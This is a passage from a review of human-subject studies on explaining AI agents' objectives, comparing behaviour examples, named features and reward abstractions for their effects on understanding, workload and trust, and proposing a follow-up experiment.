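People judged which policy was better across 18 grids most accurately when they saw the grid with the largest difference. Its advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw that grid chose correctly 72.7% of the time, against 42.0% for those who saw the feedback grid. The 42.0% is below the 50% expected from guessing, which fits the tendency to assume improvement. The feedback grid was better for the narrower question of whether an improved agent had also improved on that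 particular grid (89.8% against 77.7%).

At the end, people chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. More people in the largest-difference group chose the agent, but the difference was significant only against the random-grid group (p = 0.02, one-sided). In the largest-difference group alone, those who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who played the round themselves. That group's reliance was therefore better matched to the agent's ability, which a higher average level of trust would not have shown.

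Satisfaction followed a different pattern. Overall ratings were similar across the three groups that saw demonstrations, but people who saw the feedback grid agreed more strongly that the explanation showed how their feedback had changed the agent. It did show this for that grid, but it often misled them about the agent in general.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing grid because they knew the correct scoring. A robot still learning what its owner wants lacks that information. It could look for situations where its old and new policies act differently, but it could not tell which differences matter most to the owner.

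### Showing behaviour or naming the feature

In the mug-carrying study from the first section, Merker and colleagues compared showing teachers what a robot had learned with telling them which feature it was unsure about. The learned reward improved, by 0.021, only when the robot named the feature. It got slightly worse when the twelve teachers watched the arm carry out what it had learned, and when the robot requested demonstrations without further explanation.

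The gain depended on how the learning algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. It assumes that a person produces a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) ∝ exp[β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …],

where each β stands for how much attention the person pays to that feature. If the β for the laptop is near zero, the distance to the laptop varies for no particular reason, and the demonstration reveals almost nothing about its weight. When the robot had named the laptop, the algorithm gave the laptop a low β in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and did the reverse for the other features. It therefore learned about the laptop mostly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mostly from the old ones.

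Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So the study does not show that people gave much better demonstrations after an explanation. The explanation did provide a good reason to build the algorithm on the assumption that people were attending to the laptop, which a bare request did not.

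The participants' reports support that assumption. They overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature after an explanation, but often picked the wrong feature after watching the robot. Their demonstrations also became more variable on the features the robot had not mentioned, as one would expect if they had stopped concentrating on those.

Naming a feature still left some ambiguity, because a name alone does not specify the feature's weight or direction. When told that the robot was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could.

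Workload scores were 25.6 when the robot named the feature, 28.3 after people watched and 28.1 after the bare request, but the differences were not significant. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching, and two preferred neither. Some who liked watching said it gave them a concrete path to correct.

The study compares naming a feature with demonstrating behaviour. It does not test abstraction, because the robot named one feature and never grouped features together. The demonstration was also weak, because the robot performed a single trajectory based on its current reward, and nobody had chosen that trajectory to reveal the fault. A pair of trajectories that differed mainly in their distance from the laptop might have worked better.

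Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use pairs of that kind in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The person picks the better of two simulated trajectories instead of guiding the arm. Another twelve people tried every combination of two aids. One aid made the robot disregard what it had supposedly learned about the uncertain feature, so that its questions focused on that feature. The other was an explanation that named the feature. Each aid improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would predict. The explanation also significantly lowered workload, perhaps because these people did not have to move a heavy arm, which takes effort that an explanation cannot reduce.

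The experimenters again always told the robot which feature was uncertain. In simulations with only one uncertain feature, explanations helped most over the first few questions, and the learned reward then declined. A person who considers only the laptop gives no information about how to balance it against the other features. One participant similarly reported being unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

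### When examples are the better choice

Examples can have an advantage when people must predict what an agent will do, as in Lee's skateboard game, although they did less well than direct information in the 2022 comparison. The advantage depends on the examples showing both sides of each tradeoff, because people readily turn a one-sided set into a rule. It should also shrink as new situations become less like those in the examples.

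The other case is a reward function without readable features. A passenger would learn nothing from a list of thousands of numbers from inside a neural network, but can still watch the car drive. The methods designed to teach weights are of little use here, because Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues assume in their models that the viewer already knows the features. HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods still work because they need only the agent's action values, but they were designed to reveal competence. A designer can choose scenes that show what the agent does when the stakes are high, but can be less sure that viewers will learn why.

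Examples are weakest when someone needs to know the size of a penalty. A robot with a puddle penalty of 400 would go 390 steps out of its way to avoid a puddle. An owner who had seen it make only short detours would have no reason to expect that, but could have read the penalty from one line in a table.

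## Does a simpler explanation reduce effort, and what does it cost in understanding?

Reading a single penalty from a table is easy, but a full explanation of an agent's objective may have dozens of parts, and people may lose track before they have used them all. A simpler explanation could take less effort, but its value depends on how much understanding people lose.

### When more information overloads people

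Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people with no training in AI a program playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the program's tank had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the program did, along with an explanation in three of the four groups. One group saw bars that split the program's estimate of the future reward from each attack into types, such as damage to enemy forts. Another saw *saliency maps*, images in which brighter colours mark the parts of the game that most affected the program's estimates. A third group saw both, and the last saw neither.

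At the end, participants described how the program made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic facts, such as that the program tries to maximise its score. Only the people who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars probably contributed more than the maps. People who saw the bars, with or without maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars also helped people find a flaw in the program, which predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking enemies. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars.

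*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, adds the NASA-TLX workload ratings. People who saw only the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). People who saw both reported significantly more time pressure than the group without explanations, even after adding the separate increases for bars and for maps to that group's ratings (p = 0.015). They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

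This comparison may exaggerate the downside of combining explanations, because the combined group received more than the other two groups' explanations added together. Its participants could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the maps-only group had only one. The study didn't track eye movements, so it isn't clear how many rows participants looked at.

The extra information did not reliably help people predict the program's next move. At three of the 14 decision points, the combined group made the worst predictions and the group without explanations made the best. At one of these, a person without an explanation correctly predicted which enemy the program would attack by picking the one with the least health. Someone with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and got it wrong. But with four groups and 14 decisions,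 chance alone would put each group last three or four times, so this is weak evidence that the explanations did harm. At the three decision points with an enemy tank on the map, people who had seen the bars predicted better than people who hadn't. The program ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, and the bars made that easier to work out.

The people with the most information in this experiment had two kinds of explanation, so the results don't show the effect of shortening just one. Effort also depends on more than the amount of information. *Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that organises long records of an agent's behaviour. Thirteen of 14 people reported lower workload with it than with a baseline tool, and the median fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Some said they were still learning the interface.

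Grouping information can also give people more to learn, because a merged group such as "rough ground" is a new concept. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. Explanations that were longer or contained more concepts slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

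### Varying detail and accuracy separately

In experiments presented in 2024, Sanneman and colleagues varied the detail within one kind of explanation. They tested whether complexity (the amount of detail an abstraction keeps, in bits) is associated with workload, and whether distortion (the average squared error when someone predicts rewards from the abstraction) is associated with poorer understanding.

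In one experiment, participants had to find the shortest path that collected the most reward between two squares of the five-by-five grid. In the other, which used the 122 colours, they planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Each experiment had a smooth reward function and an irregular one. In the first experiment, the smooth reward depended on the distance from the best square, and the irregular rewards were random. In the colour experiment, the smooth reward depended on the amount of blue, and the irregular reward jumped up and down as the amount of blue increased.

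The explanation was a heat map that sorted the squares or colours into one to eight groups and showed each group's average reward. Maps made from the true rewards become more accurate as they gain groups, so the researchers made two thirds of the maps from the wrong target, such as a square's row or column, to separate the effects of complexity and accuracy. Each reward function had 15 maps, one for each combination of three targets and five levels of complexity. Each participant saw one map for the smooth reward and one for the irregular reward. After each map, they ranked parts of the grid or a set of colours by importance, chose a path and answered the NASA-TLX questions.

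Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 the colour survey. After excluding those who failed attention checks or left questions unanswered, the researchers had 45 in each. They calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, whether or not the relationship is linear.

| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
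|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Irregular colours | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

All the correlations without a p-value in the table were significant at p < 0.001. Less accurate maps were associated with worse rankings in every case, and with worse paths in both grids but not in the colour task. Workload rose significantly with complexity only in the irregular grid. With 45 people in each, the correlations of 0.24 for the smooth colours and 0.23 for the smooth grid are about equally strong evidence of a rise. The smooth colours look closer to significance, at p = 0.06, but the colour p-values appear to come from one-sided tests.

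The researchers then combined the smooth and irregular versions of each experiment in a *mixed-effects model*, which fits one line to all the answers but lets each participant have their own baseline. With D for distortion and C for complexity in bits, the lines for the grids were

ranking score = 0.35 − 0.92D

path score = 1.02 − 2.19D

workload = 79.8 + 33.5C,

and all three slopes were significant at p < 0.001. The lines for the colours were

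ranking score = 0.34 − 0.70D

path score = 0.73 − 1.11D

workload = 156.2 + 39.4C.

The slopes for ranking and workload were significant at p < 0.05, but the slope for paths was not (p = 0.12). Doubling the number of equal-sized groups adds one bit, which was associated with about 34 more points of workload in the grids and 39 in the colours.

These lines roughly show how much effort a simpler explanation saves and how much it reduces understanding. The table below applies the grid lines to four possible maps of the smooth grid.

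| Map | Bits | Distortion | Workload | Ranking score | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0.23 | 80 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Two groups, near and far from the best square | 1.0 | 0.07 | 113 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Five vertical strips | 2.3 | 0.11 | 158 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Seven groups, one for each reward | 2.5 | 0 | 165 | 0.35 | 1.02 |

(The last path score is impossible because a straight line can overshoot the maximum of 1.) Going from seven groups to two lowers the predicted workload by 31%. The ranking score also falls by about a fifth and the path score by about a seventh, so people understand somewhat less but spend substantially less effort. The five strips are worse than the two groups in every column. A designer who starts with a poor grouping can therefore reduce effort and improve understanding at the same time, and faces a trade-off only once the grouping is good.

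The predicted reduction in workload is less certain than the predicted loss of understanding. The line used to predict workload combines data from both grids, and in the smooth grid alone, complexity was not significantly related to workload.

### What the numbers leave open

With 45 people and 15 maps, an average of three people saw each map. That is enough to show a trend across all the maps, but not to compare any two maps, find the best number of groups, or detect a curve in the trend. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that workload might rise again if an explanation becomes too simple, because people then have to work out what it means. A straight line can't show workload falling and then rising.

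The published models also relate workload only to complexity and understanding only to distortion. Distortion could increase workload too, since a map made from the wrong target might be frustrating to use, and frustration is one of the six workload questions. Complexity might reduce understanding, since a detailed map could be harder to read correctly even if it is accurate. The deliberately poor maps made it possible to test both effects.

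Participants saw neither examples of an agent's behaviour nor all 25 rewards of the irregular grid separately. Showing the rewards separately, as a direct explanation, would take 4.6 bits, nearly twice as many as the most complex grid maps in the experiment. Extending the workload line that far gives a workload of 235, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't cover that range.

The ranking scores are puzzlingly low even for perfectly accurate maps. The fitted lines give a score of only about 0.35 for a map with no distortion, while ranking three items at random would average 0.4. One possible reason is that an abstraction can show items with different rewards as tied. Suppose a participant ranks eight squares with eight different rewards, and the map sorts them into two groups of four. The map shows the order of 16 of the 28 pairs and presents the other 12 as ties. Someone who copies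 it perfectly scores 16/28, or 0.57, if ties count as no answer, and 16/40, or 0.40, if each tie counts as a false statement. Guessing the order within each group would do better, at about 0.65.

So false ties limit how high the score can be. More distorted maps generally have more false ties, so distortion and ranking scores would be somewhat correlated even if everyone read every map perfectly. But a map with no distortion has no false ties, because all the squares in a group have the same reward. Ties can't explain the low scores on such maps, unless the scoring also penalised people for reporting true ties.

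A misunderstanding about signs might explain them, because the ranking goes by the size of a reward and ignores its sign. In the sample question, five regions of the grid have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Someone who understood the map perfectly but ranked the regions from best to worst would get four of the ten comparisons right and score 0.25. Participants saw a worked example before they started, but the mistake is still easy to make.

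The correlation of −0.97 in the smooth grid is also suspiciously strong, because people's answers to a real test of understanding usually vary more. The heat map stayed on the screen while participants ranked the regions, so they could largely copy the order from it, and their scores may reflect what the map contained more than what they had learned. Choosing a path takes more thought, so the correlations of −0.63 and −0.68 are better evidence that accurate abstractions help people.

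Sanneman and colleagues also note that distortion was more closely related to ranking scores for smooth rewards than for irregular ones, and suggest that smooth rewards may be better suited to abstraction. This is plausible, because neighbouring squares with similar rewards form groups that are easy to see. But the stronger correlation shows only that scores followed distortion more consistently for smooth rewards, not that people understood those rewards better.

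### Where the explanation appears

Accurate maps helped people choose paths in the grids but made no measurable difference in the colour task. This may be partly because of lucky guesses and partly because of where the explanation appeared. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same squares that participants had to cross, so they could see the rewards along each path. In the colour experiment, the heat map covered a chart of the 122 colours, and the path ran through a different grid. If a path passed nine samples, a participant had to find each sample's colour in the chart, identify its group, read off the group's reward and add up the nine rewards, then do the same for other paths.

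The workload scores are consistent with this. With only one group, there was nothing to learn from the map, yet the fitted workload was 156 in the colour task and 80 in the grids. That difference is as large as the effect of adding 2.3 bits of detail in the grids, which is equivalent to going from one group to about five. Different people took the two surveys, and the colours were hard to tell apart, so we can't be sure that the location of the map explains the whole difference.

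Anderson and colleagues saw a similar problem in their strategy game. Participants who saw only the reward bars referred to the current game state significantly less often than the other groups did when justifying their predictions. The bars were in a different part of the screen from the game map, and participants may have spent too long looking at them.

To use a table that gives "rough ground" a weight of −2.25, a person has to look at a street, decide whether its surface counts as rough ground and then apply the weight. This is closer to the colour task than to the grid, so the grid results probably overstate how much a written abstraction would help people predict the delivery robot's route. Shading the streets on a map according to the robot's penalties would remove the need to match streets to the table, but only for the streets on that map.

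### Merging details and removing them

Simplifying an explanation means either merging details or leaving them out. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested how merging details, leaving them out, and doing both affect people. The explanations were for the conclusions of a program that reasons with explicit rules, so the study isn't about rewards.

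In one of their examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it lives in water or in mud. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, that detail can't distinguish them, so the explanation can leave it out. Living in water and living in mud lead to the same conclusion, so the explanation can merge them into "water or mud".

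Both changes are safe in a precise sense. Let P be the rules, F the facts about one flower, and AS the set of conclusions that follow. Let m be the simplification. The details that m merges or removes are irrelevant if

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

for every flower in the chosen set. In words, simplifying the conclusions gives the same result as simplifying the rules and facts first and then drawing conclusions from them. Merging the delivery robot's penalties for mud and gravel would fail a test like this because the two weights differ, and the robot's choices depend on which surface it meets. Leaving out the reward for recharging would pass in a town without chargers.

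The experiment had 99 participants, who learned about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full explanations, one saw explanations with merged details, one saw explanations with irrelevant details removed, and one saw explanations with both changes. The groups with merged details only (p = 0.009) and both changes (p = 0.016) classified the new cases more accurately than the group with full explanations. Removing details alone did not significantly improve accuracy. The group with both changes also answered significantly faster than the groups with full explanations (p = 0.018) and merged details only (p = 0.017).

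Saribatur and colleagues conclude that merging improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence that removal reduces effort is indirect, because people who saw only removal were not significantly faster than people who saw full explanations. The removal-only group had 15 members, while the group that saw both changes had 44, so the study had a much better chance of detecting an effect of the combination. Answer time is also only a rough measure of effort, since people may answer quickly because a task is easy or because they have stopped trying. The accuracy results are fragile too, because the two p-values seem not to be corrected for the six possible comparisons between groups, and neither would stay below 0.05 after the simplest correction.

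Besides being simpler, the merged explanations contained facts about new cases that the full explanation of a single case left out, which may also have helped. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it lives in water has to guess whether mud counts too, unless the other example happens to show it. The merged explanation lists "water or mud", so its reader doesn't have to guess. Merging rewards instead removes information, so someone who reads "rough ground, −2.25" knows less about mud than someone who reads the original table.

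Neither kind of simplification significantly changed how confident people were or how useful they found the explanations, so a designer who relied on these ratings would have missed the gain in accuracy.

### How much detail for whom?

The average effect of a simpler explanation may hide differences between people. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this by having a person and a software robot build a house together in the video game *Minecraft*. The explanations described the robot's policy. The simpler one was a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The detailed one was a decision tree, a diagram of the conditions the robot checked and the action it took for each combination.

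In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game with nothing else to do, and the researchers paused it every two minutes to ask questions. Both explanations helped people understand how the robot was making decisions, but the tree, which was more detailed, helped more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved their ability to predict what the robot would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people played the game with the robot and tried to finish the house as quickly as possible. Each played three rounds, with the phrase, the tree or no explanation. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree did not help them significantly. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were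 also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about what they were doing as well as its decision rules.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so the explanation took up their attention and told them little. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing two clusters in the building times, and they report separate tests for each group instead of a direct test of whether the groups responded differently. Even the novices had played *Minecraft* for at least 20 hours, so the experiment doesn't show how real beginners would do.

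NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the explanations, even though building times did. Either the questionnaire did not capture the effort of dividing attention, or 30 people were too few to show it. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another teamwork task. The 14 people without explanations scored 125 on average and the 24 people with them scored 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136), and neither was the difference in reported cognitive load.

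Help that benefits beginners can be less useful to experienced people, a pattern that learning researchers call the *expertise reversal effect*. *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) found some signs of it in a simulated medical procedure. Displaying the needle's path made novices more accurate but had no comparable benefit for experts. A different aid, a small window, made experts about 12% faster, possibly because they used it to quickly check the needle's alignment. Experts may therefore benefit from an explanation if they can check it at a glance.

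Experts don't always want less detail, though. In the user study *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices tended to rate a system's explanations more positively than experts did (p = 0.082), and experts criticised the explanations for leaving things out. The *Minecraft* experts were racing against a clock, so reading took time away from building. Someone judging whether a system works properly has a different task and may need the details. The same engineer might want the delivery robot's full table of weights while certifying it but a single line while steering it around an accident, so expertise alone isn't enough to determine the right level of detail.

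Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer set the most workload a person should bear, find the corresponding complexity, and then make the most accurate abstraction of that complexity. With the line for the grids, a limit of 120 allows 1.2 bits, which is enough for two equal groups but not three. But someone whose ratings run 40 points above average would reach the limit with a single group, which shows only the average reward. That person may have less capacity to spare or may give high ratings to everything, and the questionnaire can't distinguish the two. The model also assumes that each extra bit takes everyone the same effort. To tailor explanations, a designer would need to know how hard each person finds extra detail, which the experiments did not estimate.

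Sanneman and colleagues warn that designers might choose detailed explanations that users find too demanding, and that whoever controls how an explanation is tailored may have different priorities from the person who receives it.

Letting people ask for more detail avoids some of these problems. Anderson and colleagues recommend it because at four of their 14 decision points, at least 75% of people predicted correctly without any explanation. An abstraction suits this approach because a person could open "people" to see the separate weights for pedestrians and cyclists. But if the average for "people" hides a mistyped cyclist weight, the person would have no reason to open it. Showing the range of weights next to the average, from −6 to −0.5, would add two numbers to the line and give an engineer a reason to look.

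## Do abstract explanations change how far people trust an agent?

An engineer who reads a short, clear summary of the delivery robot's objective might trust the robot more than one who works through the full table, but there is very little direct evidence for this. In two published studies, people saw abstractions of a reward function and gave their opinions, but neither study produced a clear result on trust.

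*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* links abstractions to "improved subjective assessment" in complex settings. The abstract does not mention trust, and people may rate an explanation highly without trusting the agent.

In the later heat-map experiments, Sanneman and colleagues asked people to rate seven statements about team fluency. Two concern trust, one on the map's trustworthiness and one on confidence in its help. The 90 people in the analysis rated all seven after each of two maps, giving 180 sets of ratings. The paper reports results for understanding and workload but none for these statements.

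Two thirds of the maps came from the wrong target, and participants had nothing to check them against. The unpublished ratings could therefore show whether people trusted simple maps more than detailed ones regardless of accuracy, which would be a reason for caution about abstractions in general. But participants planned every path themselves, so the experiment had no agent for them to trust.

### Varying the form and amount of an explanation

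Some experiments measured trust while varying the kind, format or length of an explanation. Their evidence is indirect because the explanations covered single decisions, rules or suggestions, not objectives.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared the most kinds. At Georgia Tech, they had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. An agent suggested an answer each time. One group saw only the suggestions, and the other seven also saw one of these explanations:

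- a sentence naming the most relevant detail in the story
- a sentence on what would have to change for the next most likely answer to win
- a decision tree with three true-or-false checks
- a probability for each answer
- the percentage of experts who chose each answer
- three similar cases with their answers
- a relevance score for every detail

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so they were testing good specimens of each kind and not the output of a working system.

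Average scores on a standard trust questionnaire ranged from 60.5 for people shown the expert percentages to 66.2 for those shown the similar cases. People without explanations averaged 63.1, higher than four of the seven groups that received them. None of the differences was significant. However, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was more than half a standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a real difference of that size, because each group had only about 36 people and there were 28 possible pairs of groups to compare.

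The agent gave wrong advice on five of the 14 main questions, each time with an explanation that supported the wrong answer. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people took its advice, right or wrong. This is useful evidence about reliance, but the set-up limited how much trust could develop. Participants were told that a different agent made each suggestion, and they saw the correct answer after every question. They could also often judge the answer for themselves, which is harder for a passenger in a self-driving car.

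Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, varied the format of an explanation but not its content. Their 231 participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a small decision tree, and participants saw the tree's rules as a diagram, text generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that text, or program code. They predicted the car's next moves in four short videos, first without the explanation and then with it.

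The format had no significant effect on the three questions about trust. This experiment is more like the delivery robot case than the experiment with stories is, because the agent acts over time and the explanation covers all its behaviour. But the rules describe what the car does in each situation, not what it is trying to achieve. The simplified text also kept the same rules in simpler wording, whereas an abstraction leaves out some of the content.

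Whether people saw the car succeed or crash may have mattered more. Before making their predictions, half of them watched a one-minute video in which the car reached a finish line, and half watched one in which it crashed. Those who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the agent. The video also appeared to affect trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion. If the effect is real, it suggests that people misjudged how far to trust the car, because it had the same policy in both videos and deserved the same trust.

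Zhou's master's thesis at Delft, *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation* (2023), varied the amount of detail in a software teammate's messages. Forty-two people each played two rounds of a search-and-rescue game with the teammate. In one round, it gave only the situation and a suggestion, such as that it had found a large rock and that they should remove it together. In the other, it also told them whether it could do the job alone, how many seconds they would save by working together, and what it would do next.

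The longer messages had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.48), workload (p = 0.98) or satisfaction (p = 0.24). Of the three experiments, this one has the explanation most like an objective, since people can tell from the number of seconds saved what the agent is trying to reduce. But it is a weak test of abstraction, because the short messages left out reasons instead of merging them, as an abstraction would, and players could do much of the task without reading the messages. Also, if people did not find the longer messages more demanding, the experiment couldn't show whether easier explanations increase trust.

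The effect of detail on trust might depend on a person's expertise. Zhou divided the players into beginners, intermediates and experts, and the effect varied somewhat between these groups, but not significantly (p = 0.084).

### Does understanding earn trust?

One argument for abstractions is that people trust what they understand. If an explanation is easier to follow, people learn more about the agent's priorities, see that they are sensible, and so trust the agent more. The argument can only justify more trust in agents whose priorities are sensible.

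The evidence that seems strongest for the argument is that participants who rated the explanations as more understandable and usable also tended to report more trust (ρ = 0.56, p < 0.0001). Silva and colleagues collected these ratings in a 30-question survey after the story questions. They take the correlation as confirmation that "an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy", although they also say that their study did not investigate causes.

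A simpler reading is that the same people gave both ratings in the same sitting, so anyone who liked the agent, or who tends to give high marks, would rate both higher. The survey scores provide some evidence of this. The group without explanations averaged 158 on the survey about explanations, while people who had seen the answer probabilities averaged 145 on the same survey, so it must partly measure a general impression of the agent.

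People who felt they had understood more tended to trust the agent more. But their explainability ratings were only weakly related to how many questions they answered correctly (ρ = 0.15) and had no detectable effect on how often they took the agent's advice.

The driving experiment tests the argument better because it measured understanding separately. People who saw the tree diagram correctly predicted an estimated 1.3 more of the four videos than people who saw the simplified text (p < 0.001). If better understanding raised trust, they should also have trusted the car more, but their trust was not significantly higher.

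That doesn't refute the argument, because it's unclear how much trust the car deserved. Half the participants had seen it crash, and a person who understands such a car well has no particular reason to trust it. Understanding may have reassured some people and alarmed others, but the researchers would have needed a second, safer car to test this. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues compared a better and a worse driving policy, and people who saw high-stakes moments were more willing to take control from the worse one. Solomon and colleagues likewise found that people who saw the most revealing examples relied on an agent in line with its ability. These results suggest that understanding gained from examples can make trust more accurate, but neither study tested abstractions.

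### Does ease earn trust on its own?

An explanation that is easy to read may also raise trust without improving understanding. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easier to process (*processing fluency*). Silva and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo showing that people usually prefer simpler explanations. Someone who reads a clear four-line summary of a robot may credit the robot with the summary's clarity. They would then trust a robot with a bad objective as readily as one with a good objective, if the summaries were equally clear.

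In the driving experiment, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree diagram (p < 0.05), although the diagram helped them predict better. People can therefore misjudge how much an explanation has helped them. However, those who saw the simplified text didn't trust the car significantly more. It is also unclear whether ease of use explains the simplified text's higher usefulness rating. The diagram and both kinds of text were all rated easier to use than the program code, but Tambwekar and Gombolay report no difference in ease between the diagram and the text.

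How easy an explanation feels also depends on the reader. People rated text as more useful than code, but the difference shrank as their experience with computer science grew. An abstraction that makes one engineer feel confident might seem vague to another.

Confidence in wrong predictions would be a more direct sign of the problem. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked people how confident they were in each prediction, and calculated

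score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b.

Here c is confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The subscript a marks predictions made after the explanation and b those made before it. Someone who answers all four questions wrongly both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on each question, scores −3.2 − (−1.6) = −1.6. The explanation made this person more confident without correcting any of their predictions.

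The tree diagram scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text on this measure, and the code scored 1.4 points higher; both differences were significant. But the score combines knowledge with confidence, so the simplified text's lower score could mean that it taught people less or that it made them overconfident. Only overconfidence would support the argument about ease. The average confidence in wrong answers for each format would help to distinguish the two explanations.

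Zhou's results also suggest that ease affects satisfaction more than trust. In a regression analysis, players who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the agent's messages (p < 0.001), but a similar model did not predict their trust (p = 0.69). However, the reported workload was for the whole rescue game, and reading messages was a small part of the game.

Of the 28 players who explained why they preferred one version of the robot, 12 gave reasons unrelated to its explanations, such as that it was smarter or moved faster, even though the versions differed only in their messages. Some players may have had a better round for other reasons and credited the robot, which would make trust ratings a noisy measure of an explanation's effect.

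Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a 2024 experiment, led by Silva, that comes closer to showing actual harm. An assistant adapted its explanations to each user. People inappropriately followed its advice more often when it adapted only to their preferences than when it balanced those preferences against their performance. This is the strongest hint that a pleasing explanation can lead to undeserved reliance. But the preferred explanations may also have been less informative, making the assistant's errors harder to notice. In that case, the cause would be missing information rather than how easy or pleasant the explanations were.

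### When the abstraction leaves out the fault

Missing information is a particularly serious problem for abstractions. For example, the average for "people" hides the mistyped cyclist weight, so an engineer could study that line carefully, understand it and still approve the robot. The engineer's trust would be undeserved because the line hides the error, and the line would be just as misleading if it were harder to read.

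Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that abstractions may be less faithful than other explanations, and that some researchers think such approximate explanations should be avoided altogether. They reply that many systems offer no explanation at all, so an approximate one still has practical value. This is a fair defence when there is no other explanation, but a much weaker one when a full table of weights exists and the reader is responsible for safety.

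In the Georgia Tech experiment, people who received no explanation trusted the agent about as much as everyone else. This gives little support to the concern that a reassuring summary makes people less wary of an agent than they would be with no explanation.

An abstraction can also make people trust a good agent less than it deserves. Someone who knows only the average for "rough ground" may expect the robot to avoid gravel, then see it drive straight over it. The robot has done what its objective requires, but to this person it looks as if the robot has malfunctioned or the explanation was false. Someone with the full table would not be surprised. So an abstraction might raise trust at first and lower it later, as these small surprises add up.

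### An experiment that could separate these effects

To tell these effects apart, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the agent as well as the explanation. It could use three versions of the delivery robot. The first has the correct weights. The second has a reward of 35 for recharging instead of 3.5, so it will go up to 34 steps out of its way to reach a charger. This fault is still visible in the abstraction because recharging has its own line. The third has the cyclist weight of −0.5, which the abstraction hides.

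Participants would first learn what the robot's owner wants. Each would then see one robot's objective as a full table, as examples of behaviour or as a four-line abstraction, which makes nine groups. Before each of several deliveries, they would choose between letting the robot drive and planning the route themselves, which would take longer. A bonus for good deliveries would give them a reason to choose carefully. The researchers would also measure understanding, workload and reported trust.

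For people who see the abstraction, the two arguments predict the following levels of trust.

| Robot | If trust follows understanding | If trust follows ease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | High | High |
| Fault visible in the abstraction | Low | High |
| Fault hidden by the abstraction | High | High |

Only the robot with the visible fault can distinguish between the arguments. With the hidden-fault robot, people who see the full table have a chance to notice the −0.5 and stop relying on it, so comparing them with people who see the abstraction would show how much harm the missing detail does.

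Ease of reading also needs a separate test, because an abstraction changes both how much effort the reader needs and what they can learn. Two more groups could read the same four lines, one as a clean table and the other as a dense paragraph. If the group with the table relied more on both good and faulty robots, the layout would have caused the increase.

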